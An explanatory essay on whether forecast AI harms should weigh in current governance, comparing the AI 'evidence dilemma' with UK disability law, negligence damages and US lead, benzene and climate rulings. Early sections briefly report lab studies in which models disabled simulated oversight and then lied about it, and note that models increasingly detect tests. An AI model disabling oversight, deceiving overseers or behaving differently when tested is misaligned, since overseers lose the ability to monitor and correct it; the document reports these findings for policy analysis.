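# Whether forecast future AI harms should count in present governance decisions

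## What does it mean for a forecast harm to count now?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Part of it responds to *observed harms*, meaning documented damage that has already happened. Another part responds to damage that researchers expect as AI systems become more capable. This is a kind of *forecast harm*, which is damage that has not happened but that someone predicts, with some probability, for a later time. People disagree about how much forecast harms should count in decisions made today.

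The International AI Safety Report contains much of the public evidence on both. Governments initiated this review of research at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and especially *frontier AI*, the most capable of these at a given time.

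Fraud with cloned voices and faked video is a clear case of observed harm. In the second edition of the review, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. They also cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Although these harms have been observed, nobody has a reliable figure for the total. Victims of fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment, and most of the evidence comes from incident databases rather than population studies.

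Loss of control is a forecast harm. Bengio and colleagues define it as scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as carrying out long plans and evading oversight, and a tendency to use them against human control. People would also have to deploy the systems where they had the opportunity to do so. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems did not yet have the capabilities. Some of the experts they cite think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

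Some elements of the forecast harms have already appeared in laboratories. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio, interviewed in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". These observations are a reason to revise the probability of the forecast, but they are not observations of the harm itself, because the oversight was simulated and nobody lost anything.

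### The evidence dilemma

Evidence about the effects of AI takes time to collect, and developers release new systems in the meantime. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) called this problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, it may leave society unprepared or find that mitigation is no longer possible, for instance after a sudden leap in capabilities.

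The *evidence dilemma* is the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Acting early risks a *false alarm*, a warning that led, or would have led, to action against a harm that was not coming. Waiting risks a *missed harm*, one that happened because a warning was absent or ignored. The choice depends heavily on the *lead time*, the time needed to put a protective measure in place after deciding on it. A country that takes three years to pass and apply a law has to decide three years before the harm arrives, on whatever evidence it has then.

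The first edition faced this problem itself. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published in January, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought was out of reach. Bengio had to add a note asking readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written.

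In 2026 Bengio and colleagues restated the dilemma with more emphasis on the risks of acting early. Early interventions might be "ineffective or even harmful", and might become entrenched. They say evidence is scarce because researchers cannot yet reliably predict or explain what a model will do, and because developers keep private much of what they know about training data and internal tests. Competition between companies and slow legislation make the dilemma worse. Both would persist even with good evidence, so better science would ease the dilemma but not guarantee a timely decision.

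How thin the evidence is depends on the risk. The reviewers say that harms from AI-generated media and from cybersecurity vulnerabilities now have robust empirical evidence. For other risks, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies under controlled conditions and theoretical analysis. Their findings on six risks, again from evidence published before December 2025, were these:

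| Risk | What researchers had found | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal use of fake content | Many documented cases of fraud, extortion and intimate imagery | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Cyberattacks | Criminal and state-associated groups used AI in operations; in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
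| Manipulation | In experiments, AI changed people's beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans did | Whether the effect carries over to ordinary life on a large scale |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Systems could supply expert-level laboratory instructions | How far the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds attackers back |
| Job losses | No effect on overall employment; signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations | How large the later effect will be |
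| Loss of control | Rudimentary versions of some relevant behaviours in laboratories | Whether it will happen at all, and when |

Most of these risks are partly observed and partly forecast. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, for example, and the forecast is that less skilled people will carry out worse attacks. For the second edition, the reviewers narrowed their scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered. Their list therefore leans towards more uncertain risks, and they warn that including a risk does not mean it is likely or calls for policy action.

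A scientific panel that the United Nations set up in 2025 has since adopted the term. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions but may not have it until it is too late to make them. That wording emphasizes the danger of waiting and mostly omits the downsides of acting too soon. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, so its agreement with the earlier review is not independent confirmation.

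### Four ways to count a forecast

The UN panel's mandate keeps it from prescribing policy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who was under no such limit, told governments "do not wait" when he presented the panel's findings (UN News, 2026). That advice does not specify what governments should do instead, and a forecast can support at least four quite different answers.

The mildest way to count a forecast harm is to gather evidence about it. Even someone who thinks the harm improbable may want to know more, and testing a model does not prohibit anything. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts eleven jurisdictions with AI safety institutes or similar bodies that test models. It also lists voluntary testing arrangements between a US government centre and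 five developers. But testing is a limited way out of the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after release.

A government can also prepare by strengthening critical infrastructure, paying for tools that detect AI-generated content, or training the institutions that would have to respond to an attack. These measures are useful under several forecasts, and some would help even if the harm that prompted them never came, since defenses that protect a power grid against AI-assisted hackers also protect it against other hackers.

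A forecast can also set a condition that triggers a measure later. An *if-then commitment* is a rule fixed in advance that requires a specific measure once someone observes a specific capability or event. The forecast determines what to look for and how to respond, but the burdensome step is taken only after the observation. Bengio suggested in 2025 that such early-warning arrangements may reduce the dilemma. They can do so only if the test detects the capability early enough for the measure to take effect before the harm occurs.

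The most demanding use of a forecast is as a reason to restrict something now. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. After finding that its unreleased model Mythos could detect severe vulnerabilities in all major web browsers and operating systems, the AI company Anthropic gave several organisations access to it so that they could secure their systems. A regulator can go further and require a developer to show evidence of safety before any release, so that a lack of evidence counts against the product. Under any such restriction, people with legitimate uses are certain to lose something immediately, in return for protection from a harm that might never have come.

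These uses call for different degrees of confidence. A minister who puts the chance of some disaster at one in a thousand can pay for tests, support a trigger and vote against a ban without contradicting herself. A critic who complains that speculation is driving policy may object only to restriction, not to a testing institute. It helps to establish which use is in dispute before asking whether the forecast is good enough for it.

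### Later, uncertain, or badly forecast

People may give a forecast harm less weight than an observed one because it would happen later, because it is uncertain, or because they distrust the method behind the forecast. They often give these reasons together, but some are much stronger than others.

Delay is the easiest to put into numbers. Economists compare effects at different dates with a discount rate, a percentage by which the weight of an effect shrinks for each year that it lies ahead. At a constant rate *r*, a harm of size *H* that is *t* years away has a present weight of

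*H* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, a harm of 100 counts as 97 if it is one year away, 84 at five years, 71 at ten, 50 at twenty and 18 at fifty. The discount therefore removes most of a harm fifty years away, but very little over the few years that AI policy usually concerns. Bengio reported in 2025 that some experts thought the larger risks were decades away, while others thought harm to whole societies was possible within the next few years. For the second group, delay alone is a poor reason to set the harm aside.

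Some philosophers think a harm should not count for less merely because it happens later. In 1928, the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a person who leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The cut hurts as much as it would have the next day, so it is hard to see why the date should make it matter less. Discounting lives at 3.5% a year also has the awkward result that one death today would outweigh five deaths fifty years from now.

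These philosophers can still accept other reasons for a discount rate. If later generations are richer, a given loss of money will hurt them less, and money a government does not spend now can earn a return. Parfit argued that each of these reasons should be counted separately, because they do not grow with time at one steady rate and do not apply equally to every kind of harm. Defenders of a discount for time itself answer that without one, the present generation might owe almost unlimited sacrifices to the far larger number of people still to come. This objection is strongest over centuries and has little bearing on a harm expected within five years.

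Uncertainty about whether a harm will happen affects how much it counts far more than delay does. In the simplest calculation, a harm counts in proportion to its probability, so a harm of 100 with a one-in-ten chance counts as 10. If it is also five years away, discounting at 3.5% a year reduces that to 8.4. If a second adviser puts the chance at one in a hundred, the figure falls to 0.84. The disagreement about probability changes the answer tenfold, while the five-year delay changes it by about a sixth.

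Distrust of the method is a different complaint, directed at the number itself. A critic may grant that loss of control would be terrible and that forecasters place it in the near future, but deny that they have any sound way of arriving at one in ten rather than one in ten thousand. A poor method can err in either direction, so this complaint does not by itself reduce the probability to zero. Experts had expected less of the technology than o3 delivered, for example, although that was a mistake about capability and is not direct evidence of how well anyone predicts damage. Distrust does support a demand for better evidence, which is already one of the ways a forecast can count.

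Law and medicine are useful comparisons because both routinely deal with *progressive conditions*, which tend to get worse over time, while they are still mild. A *prognosis* is a judgement of how a condition is likely to develop, with or without treatment. A doctor may have to choose whether to treat a patient who feels well. A court may have to decide whether someone whose illness barely limits them so far already has a claim to legal protection. Neither can always wait to see whether the prognosis comes true, so both professions have had to work out how much a prognosis can justify. Doctors have an advantage over AI policymakers because they can check a prognosis against the records of earlier patients, and nobody has comparable records for frontier AI.

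## How does the law treat a person whose condition is expected to get worse?

British equality law gives a prognosis an exact legal effect. Employers must not discriminate against disabled workers, and they must make reasonable adjustments for them, such as different hours or equipment. To count as disabled, a person ordinarily needs a physical or mental impairment with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on normal day-to-day activities. Somebody in the early stages of motor neurone disease may not meet that test yet. Paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the *Equality Act 2010* deals with such people in four steps:

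1. The person has a progressive condition.
2. The condition has caused an impairment that already has some effect on normal day-to-day activities.
3. That effect is not yet substantial.
4. The condition is likely to result in an impairment whose effect is substantial.

When all four are true, the law treats the person as if the substantial effect were already present. This is a *deeming rule*, a legal rule that treats something as true when it is not, or not yet. The person must still show that the impairment is long-term, which usually means it has lasted, or is likely to last, at least twelve months.

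The official *Equality Act 2010 guidance on matters to be taken into account* gives the example of an eight-year-old boy with muscular dystrophy. He has cramps and some weakness, and his doctors expect that he will eventually have serious difficulty walking, running and climbing stairs. The Act protects him now if someone can show, usually with a medical prognosis, that the effects are likely to become substantial. A patient can stop being covered by paragraph 8, for instance after surgery that removes every adverse effect.

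People with cancer, HIV infection or multiple sclerosis count as disabled from the day of diagnosis, even if they feel well, according to the government's page *Definition of disability under the Equality Act 2010*. Parliament has in effect made one prognosis for everyone with these diseases, so tribunals do not have to make one for each patient.

A predisposition alone, such as a gene that raises the risk of a disease, does not meet paragraph 8, because it has no present effect on what the person can do. In 2001 the Disability Rights Commission wanted the law of the time to cover genetic predisposition. The government replied, in Hansard's *HL Deb 20 November 2001 vol 628 c126WA* (2001), that it was not certain such a person would develop an impairment. The lack of a present effect explains the exclusion better, because paragraph 8 does not require certainty that a condition will get worse.

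Ministers preferred voluntary measures, such as the moratorium on insurers' use of predictive genetic tests mentioned in BioCentre's *Discrimination Law Review* (2007). Some lawyers think another part of the 2010 Act may help. Shortly before the Act came into force, Progress Educational Trust's *Is genetic discrimination fear of disability* argued that an employer who refuses someone a job over a predisposition could be breaching it. The employer would probably answer that he acted on a risk of disability and never believed the applicant was disabled. UK Human Rights Blog's *Should we outlaw genetic discrimination?* (2012) left open whether that answer would succeed.

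### How likely is "likely"?

The leading case on the word came from Northern Ireland. Elizabeth Boyle, a stock controller at SCA Packaging, had had two operations for nodules on her vocal cords. After the second, in 1992, she kept them from returning with a strict regime of sipping water all day, cutting telephone calls short and trying not to shout. In 2000 the company decided to remove the wall between her office and the stock control room. She expected the noise to damage her voice and asked the company to keep the wall. It refused, and later made her redundant.

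Boyle's condition was under control rather than progressive, so her claim rested on a related rule, which counted her as disabled if her nodules were "likely" to have a substantial effect without treatment. Under official guidance in Northern Ireland and an English precedent, "likely" meant more probable than not. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, overruled that precedent and held that the word means "could well happen".

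Lord Rodger reasoned from medical practice. In the passage reproduced in the Global Health and Human Rights Database, he observed that doctors prescribe when the risk of relapse is significant enough to make treatment worthwhile, even if it is 50% or less, unless the side effects are especially unpleasant or the drug costs too much. He thus tied the legal test to the *treatment threshold*, the probability of later harm above which treating now does more good than harm. The judges also thought that medical witnesses would be more comfortable assessing whether a risk was real than putting a percentage on it. And they did not want an employer to be able to ignore a serious risk just because its probability fell below one half.

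In *Case Comment* (2009), the barrister Karon Monaghan welcomed the ruling as realistic, pointing out that in many cases nobody can determine what would happen if treatment stopped. She also expected the new meaning to apply wherever "likely" appeared in the disability legislation, and the current guidance does apply it to progressive conditions. Boyle settled her claim, according to the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *£125,000 for Woman In Settlement Of Landmark Discrimination Case*.

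A later case about type 2 diabetes lowered the threshold further. Ladbrokes, a chain of betting shops, dismissed a Mr Taylor in November 2013, and he claimed disability discrimination. The employment judge decided that Taylor was not disabled, because there was only a small possibility that his diabetes would progress, especially if he improved his diet and exercised. Taylor appealed, and in *Taylor v Ladbrokes Betting and Gaming Ltd* (2016), Judge Hand of the Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed with the reasoning about small possibilities. He read Boyle to mean that a doctor would ask whether people with the condition are at risk of deterioration and whether some proportion of them will suffer it. If so, deterioration is "likely" for an individual with the condition even if the possibility is small, and the risk does not have to pass a particular percentage.

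Taken literally, this makes the word almost redundant. Some people with any progressive condition will get worse, so nearly everyone with such a condition and a mild symptom would qualify. Lord Rodger had referred to a significant risk, which is a more demanding standard. Judge Hand's remark also did not decide the case, because he sent it back for better evidence.

The first judge wrongly believed that type 2 diabetes progresses to type 1. The expert, Dr Hurel, had written that diabetes damages nerves, eyes, kidneys and the heart, usually at least 10 to 20 years after it begins. But he was asked mostly about the year before the dismissal, and his answers, in Judge Hand's words, "mixed together the present and the future". Judge Hand wanted Dr Hurel either to answer clearer questions or to give evidence in person. Judge Hand did not decide whether a tribunal may hold it against a claimant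 that he could have changed his habits.

The threshold for likelihood remains low. In *Alcian Roofe-Stewart v MacIntyre Care Ltd* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal considered a care worker whose connective tissue disease had been dormant for several years. An employment judge had ruled that its serious effects were not likely to recur. On appeal, Judge Auerbach found that conclusion unsafe given the low threshold. He was also troubled that nobody seemed to have considered obtaining a medical report on the point. A tribunal can therefore accept a modest probability and still require competent evidence for it, and a government can treat a forecast about AI the same way.

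### American courts look for present effects

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) has no counterpart to paragraph 8. It defines a disability as an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity, and judges have given much weight to the present tense. The starting point is *Bragdon v. Abbott*, a 1998 US Supreme Court case. Sidney Abbott had HIV but no symptoms, and her dentist refused to fill a cavity at his surgery. *Anticipating Disability*, an article in the *California Law Review*, traces how the justices dealt with her lack of symptoms.

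Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, held that HIV infection is an impairment from the moment of infection because the virus immediately begins to damage white blood cells. He also found that the infection substantially limited Abbott's ability to have children, since she might pass it on to a partner or a child. He therefore did not have to decide whether a condition with only future effects would qualify. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that Abbott could still do everything that having a child requires. He warned that, under her argument, everyone with a genetic marker for a serious disease would be "disabled" today because of something that might happen later.

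Rehnquist's warning is about how many people the law would cover. Most people probably carry a marker for some condition, so a category based on markers would include almost everyone and not protect any particular group. British law avoids this problem by requiring some present effect. American judges have taken a similar approach, though no statute spells it out. In *Darby v. Childvine*, an employer dismissed a woman who had had a double mastectomy. She did not have cancer, but she carried the BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of it. The trial judge threw out her claim. An appeal court revived it because she also alleged that she already had abnormal cell growth, but it agreed that a mutation that merely predisposes someone to cancer is not itself a disability.

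Employers can also use a forecast of disability against a worker. *Anticipating Disability* distinguishes two kinds of claim. In *anticipatory accommodations* claims, people ask for help now so that they do not become disabled later. A grocery manager, for example, lost a case that arose from his support for staff who wanted leave because they feared catching COVID-19. *Preemptive disability stigma* claims concern employers and others who treat people badly because they expect them to become disabled. The article argues that stigma claims fit disability law better, since stereotypes about disability can hurt someone who has no disability. American courts have mostly rejected stigma claims.

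Better predictions make this gap more serious. Hoffman (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Data*, describes AI models that predict heart disease from photographs of the retina. A doctor can use the result to advise a patient, but an employer could use it to turn away a healthy applicant who might become expensive to insure. The prediction may also be wrong, because health records contain many errors. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act already bars employers and health insurers from discriminating against healthy people based on genetic information. Hoffman would extend the ADA to anyone whom an employer regards as likely to develop an impairment. She accepts that this would cover every American, but replies that laws against race and sex discrimination do too.

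In Britain, paragraph 8 helped a worker whose condition was wrongly expected to get worse. Lisa Coffey was a police officer with mild hearing loss that was not progressive. When she first applied to join the police, in Wiltshire, she fell just short of the hearing standard but passed a practical test, and Green's *Perceived disability discrimination and future disabilities* notes that her hearing did not affect her work in any way. She later asked to transfer to Norfolk. An acting chief inspector there refused, and Lewis Silkin's *Discrimination because of a perceived disability is unlawful confirms Court of Appeal* (2019) records that the Norfolk force did not give her a practical test of its own. The Court of Appeal held in 2019 that the refusal was direct discrimination. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *Disability discrimination* explains that the refusal rested on a mistaken perception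 that her condition was progressive. If that forecast had been true, it would have brought Coffey within the Act, and she could rely on it in her claim against the force.

### Paying for a disease that has not arrived

In a negligence claim, the defendant may have to pay for an illness that the claimant does not have. English courts normally award damages only once, so if an injured person may get worse, the judge estimates the chance and adds a proportionate sum. Suppose a worker has asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, for which a court would award £60,000, and a 5% chance of a cancer that would add £200,000. The judge adds 5% of £200,000, or £10,000, and the worker receives £70,000. He keeps the extra £10,000 if he never develops the cancer, but normally gets nothing more towards the £200,000 loss if he does.

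Section 32A of the Senior Courts Act 1981 lets a court award provisional damages instead. The claimant must show a chance of developing a serious disease or seriously deteriorating as a result of the defendant's act. The court can then award £60,000 on the assumption that the cancer will not develop, and allow the worker to return for more if it does. The order names the disease and normally sets a period for the second claim. Across a hundred such workers, the defendant still expects to pay a total of £1 million for cancer, but the money goes to the five who fall ill.

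This arrangement closely resembles an if-then commitment, with the named disease as the trigger. Both are hard to apply to gradual change. In *Willson v Ministry of Defence* (1991), a man with an injured ankle faced a risk of arthritis. The judge said the chance had to be measurable rather than fanciful, which is not a high bar. But he refused provisional damages because arthritis develops gradually, so no clear-cut event would trigger a second claim. Anyone writing a trigger for an AI capability that improves a little with each model faces the same problem.

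Section 32A helps only people who already have a valid claim. *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007) decided whether people who have only a risk can claim. The claimants had inhaled asbestos at work and developed pleural plaques, patches of thickened tissue on the lining of the lungs. The plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into anything worse. But they show that a person has inhaled asbestos, which may separately cause fatal cancer, and the claimants were understandably anxious. English courts had awarded modest damages in such cases for about twenty years.

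The House of Lords rejected these claims. The judges held that a negligence claim requires damage, and that symptomless plaques did not leave anyone appreciably worse off. The risk of disease and worry about it did not count as damage either, and the claimants could not combine the three into a valid claim. Lord Hoffmann acknowledged that courts do compensate for risk and anxiety once a claimant has some real physical injury. A man with a small chance of cancer can therefore get compensation for that risk if he is already slightly breathless, but not if he has no symptoms.

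The Scottish Parliament reversed this result in 2009 by making pleural plaques a ground for compensation, and the Northern Ireland Assembly did the same in 2011. Insurers challenged the Scottish statute and lost.

American courts have argued over a more modest remedy called medical monitoring, in which the defendant pays for regular check-ups. Michael Buckley, the pipefitter in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997), had worked in asbestos dust at Grand Central Terminal in New York for about an hour a day over three years. He had no symptoms, but his experts put his added risk of death at between 1% and 5%. He asked the railway to pay for his distress and for medical monitoring. The second claim is attractive because the worker needs the check-ups now, whether or not he ever falls ill.

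The Supreme Court rejected both claims under the federal statute that covers railway workers. Justice Breyer noted that tens of millions of people may have had contact with substances that might justify some monitoring. He warned that liability to them could be unlimited, and that money spent on healthy people might not be available for the sick. He objected in particular to lump-sum awards, and noted that some state courts had preferred a supervised fund. Justice Ginsburg would have allowed a monitoring claim, because she thought workers should be able to recover the cost of check-ups that their employer's negligence had made necessary.

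State courts remain divided. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), a landfill had contaminated the wells of several hundred residents. The Supreme Court of New Jersey made the township pay for medical surveillance but refused damages for the increased risk of disease, which nobody had been able to quantify.

### Is a risk already a harm?

Buckley would have had a simpler case if being exposed to a risk were itself a harm. The philosopher and legal scholar Claire Finkelstein defends that view in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), separating the harm of being at risk from the harm of the eventual outcome. On her view, people have an interest in not being exposed to danger, and someone who exposes them to it sets back that interest whether or not the outcome occurs. Similarly, a chance of a benefit has value, so someone who steals a lottery ticket before the draw takes something of value even if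 the ticket would have lost.

Stephen Perry, a philosopher of law, disputes this in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995). His objection depends on what a probability is. If "5%" is how often a disease occurs in a group, it describes the group, and Buckley belonged to many groups at once: pipefitters, men of his age, people with his particular lungs. Each may have a different rate, and it is hard to say which is *his* risk. If "5%" instead expresses how much we know, it measures our ignorance. The fibres may already have determined whether Buckley would fall ill, and our ignorance of the outcome does not damage his health.

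Thomas Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), raises what he calls the interference objection, that a risk as such does not interfere with the interests of the person who bears it. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger, but the chamber is empty. The stranger wakes up with nothing changed. If she finds out, she may be frightened or move house, but those real losses come from her knowledge of the risk. A defender of Finkelstein can reply that the stranger had a strong interest in not being a target, and that being shot at set back that interest.

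Perry and Rowe have the stronger argument about compensation, because it is difficult to name a loss that money should repair when the risk never materialized. Their argument is much weaker against regulation. The man with the revolver did something seriously wrong even if he harmed nobody, and the police would be right to stop him before he fired. A government that restricts a dangerous activity therefore has to show that the risk is large enough to justify the burden of the restriction, but not that exposure to the risk is itself a harm.

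### Protecting someone and burdening someone

British law protects people on the basis of a prognosis more readily than it makes others compensate them for one. A woman with mild joint pain and a diagnosis of lupus may bring a discrimination claim because her condition could well get worse, but a man in England with pleural plaques gets no compensation for his small chance of developing fatal cancer.

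The contrast is partly one of degree. Protecting a worker also costs money, as it did for SCA Packaging, but paragraph 8 does not make an employer pay for the later illness. The duty to make adjustments arises only when a worker is already at a substantial disadvantage, and it requires only reasonable steps. Compensation law also counts small chances once a claimant has an injury. Both therefore require something in the present and then accept a fairly low probability of later harm, though compensation law sets a higher threshold for the present injury. American law fits the pattern less well. The ADA does not protect people on the basis of a prognosis alone, but the genetic information statute protects them on the basis of one kind of prediction, and some states make polluters pay for check-ups for people who are not ill.

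AI regulation, like a compensation claim, burdens other people. A licence requirement or a ban restricts developers who may have harmed nobody and customers who wanted to use the product. That is a good reason to require stronger evidence for a forecast before restricting a system than before paying for tests or making a hospital's computers more secure. It is a weaker reason to wait for injury. The courts could reject Rothwell's and Buckley's claims knowing that either man might sue if he later fell ill, but a later claim is useful only if the defendant can pay and money can repair the loss. No developer could compensate the victims of an attack that killed a million people, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

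Developers could still fairly make Coffey's complaint. The Norfolk force relied on a general expectation about hearing loss when it could have given her a practical test, and a regulator that restricts a whole class of AI models may be doing much the same. But a model that behaves differently when it detects a test can pass and still be dangerous, so a regulator would learn less from a good result than the Wiltshire police learned from Coffey's.

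## When may courts and regulators act before harm has happened?

Regulators usually deal with risks to thousands or millions of people. They cannot ask a doctor for a prognosis of each one, and most of the people at risk will never be harmed. Public law, which governs public authorities, therefore has its own tests for when they may act. Two American decisions are a useful starting point because a regulator with incomplete evidence won the first and another regulator lost the second.

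### Lead and benzene

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages over five years, although scientists could hardly isolate its effects on health. Manufacturers had added lead since 1923 to improve engine performance, and in the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained it. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous at high doses and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, some children ate flakes of old paint, and lead in the blood has the same effect whatever its source. The EPA relied on a section of the Clean Air Act about fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare".

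The manufacturers challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Three judges first set the rule aside by two votes to one. All nine then reheard the case, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), and upheld the rule by five to four.

The manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, rejected both arguments. He reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it leaves the town untouched. He also reasoned that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, with no fixed probability threshold, so a small chance of grave harm may justify action as much as a large chance of lesser harm.

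Wright relied on an earlier case about a mining company that discharged asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. The medical theory that swallowing the fibres causes cancer was unproved, but the judges still found a danger to health. Because the risk was somewhat remote, they gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of ordering it to stop at once. EPA also reduced lead gradually.

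Another section of the same Act was stricter, allowing EPA to set national air-quality standards only for pollutants that had an "adverse effect", which Wright took to mean actual harm. He thought it reasonable for Congress to require stronger evidence for these standards because they were more disruptive. They set off a long chain of compulsory measures in every state, and protecting health took priority over cost.

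Later evidence supported the reduction of lead. Annest and colleagues found in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (1983) that average blood lead in the United States fell by about 37% in those four years, closely following the decline in leaded petrol.

The second case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), concerned benzene, a chemical used in solvents and motor fuel. Studies had linked leukaemia to high exposure, including one group of studies on Turkish shoemakers who had breathed air with 150 to 650 parts of benzene per million. The American workplace limit was already 10 parts per million, and there was little evidence about the risk at that level. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) still lowered the limit to 1 part per million. It presumed that a cancer-causing substance had no safe level unless someone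 proved otherwise, then chose the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four, but the five disagreed about why. Four of them held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk in the workplace, and that it had avoided this duty by leaving it to industry to prove safety. The fifth thought Congress had given OSHA too much power without guidance.

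Justice Stevens illustrated "significant" risk with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2% benzene. These examples give limited guidance because the second risk is a million times the first and only three justices supported this part of the opinion.

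The risk that the benzene rule addressed may have been near the upper figure. One estimate the justices discussed was that the stricter limit would save two lives every six years among 30,000 workers. That is one death prevented a year for every 90,000 workers, or about one for every 2,000 workers over a 45-year career. Stevens objected that OSHA had not made a finding on whether this was enough, and he did not say whether he thought it was.

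The same three justices said OSHA had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed. This is much easier than showing that any particular worker would probably fall ill. A regulator who is 60% confident that a chemical will kill one exposed worker in a thousand could meet that standard. OSHA could make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, and did not need scientific certainty. It could also require medical tests for workers exposed to less than the permitted level, so that it would learn if it had set the limit too high.

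OSHA carried out the analysis and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. Nicholson and Landrigan, in *Quantitative Assessment of Lives Lost Due to Delay in the Regulation of Occupational Exposure to Benzene* (1989), estimated that exposures above that limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. If they are right, the delay allowed harm that an earlier limit would have prevented. The Court was responsible for only part of the delay, because OSHA took seven years after the judgment to produce a new rule.

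The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. EPA had reviewed the science in three successive documents and concluded that lead from petrol posed a significant risk, while OSHA had relied on a presumption. Neither court required proof that someone had already been harmed. They differed more in how much they trusted the regulator. The D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of the law, but in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

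### A climate finding made and withdrawn

In 1977 Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public, which confirmed the approach in *Ethyl*. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and rejected EPA's reasons for declining to regulate them. In December 2009 EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. It relied partly on projections of future warming, so a forecast became part of the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. EPA made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities.

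EPA rescinded the 2009 finding in a final rule published on 18 February 2026 and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles at the same time. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, which tracks the dispute, EPA now argues that the Act does not cover pollutants without immediate and direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. When it proposed the change in 2025, EPA also argued that climate science was too uncertain, but it did not include that among its stated grounds for the final rule. The dispute is therefore mainly about which dangers the Act covers and whether regulation would help, and much less about the quality of the forecast.

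States, cities, health organisations and others have challenged the rescission in the D.C. Circuit. In May 2026, a group of young people asked the court to suspend it during the case. They argued that the extra emissions would threaten their lives (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). The court refused on 5 October (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*). The refusal leaves the rescission in effect for now but does not decide whether it is lawful.

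On 14 September EPA (2026) also announced the repeal of most of the previous administration's greenhouse gas requirements for power plants and proposed to remove the rest. In *Split over EPA's proposal to drop greenhouse gas rules for power plants*, Hassanein describes a joint objection from the attorneys general of 22 states, who pointed to climate damage that their states already suffer. Seventeen years after the original finding, its defenders can point to observed harm as well as forecasts, but so far that has not kept it in force. Three of the four dissenters in *Massachusetts* still serve on the Supreme Court, but, as *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* notes, none of the five justices in the majority will be there if the dispute reaches it.

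### Precaution in Europe

European Union law addresses the same problem through the *precautionary principle*. Under a widely used version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions also require anyone proposing an activity to prove that it is safe, much as OSHA did with benzene.

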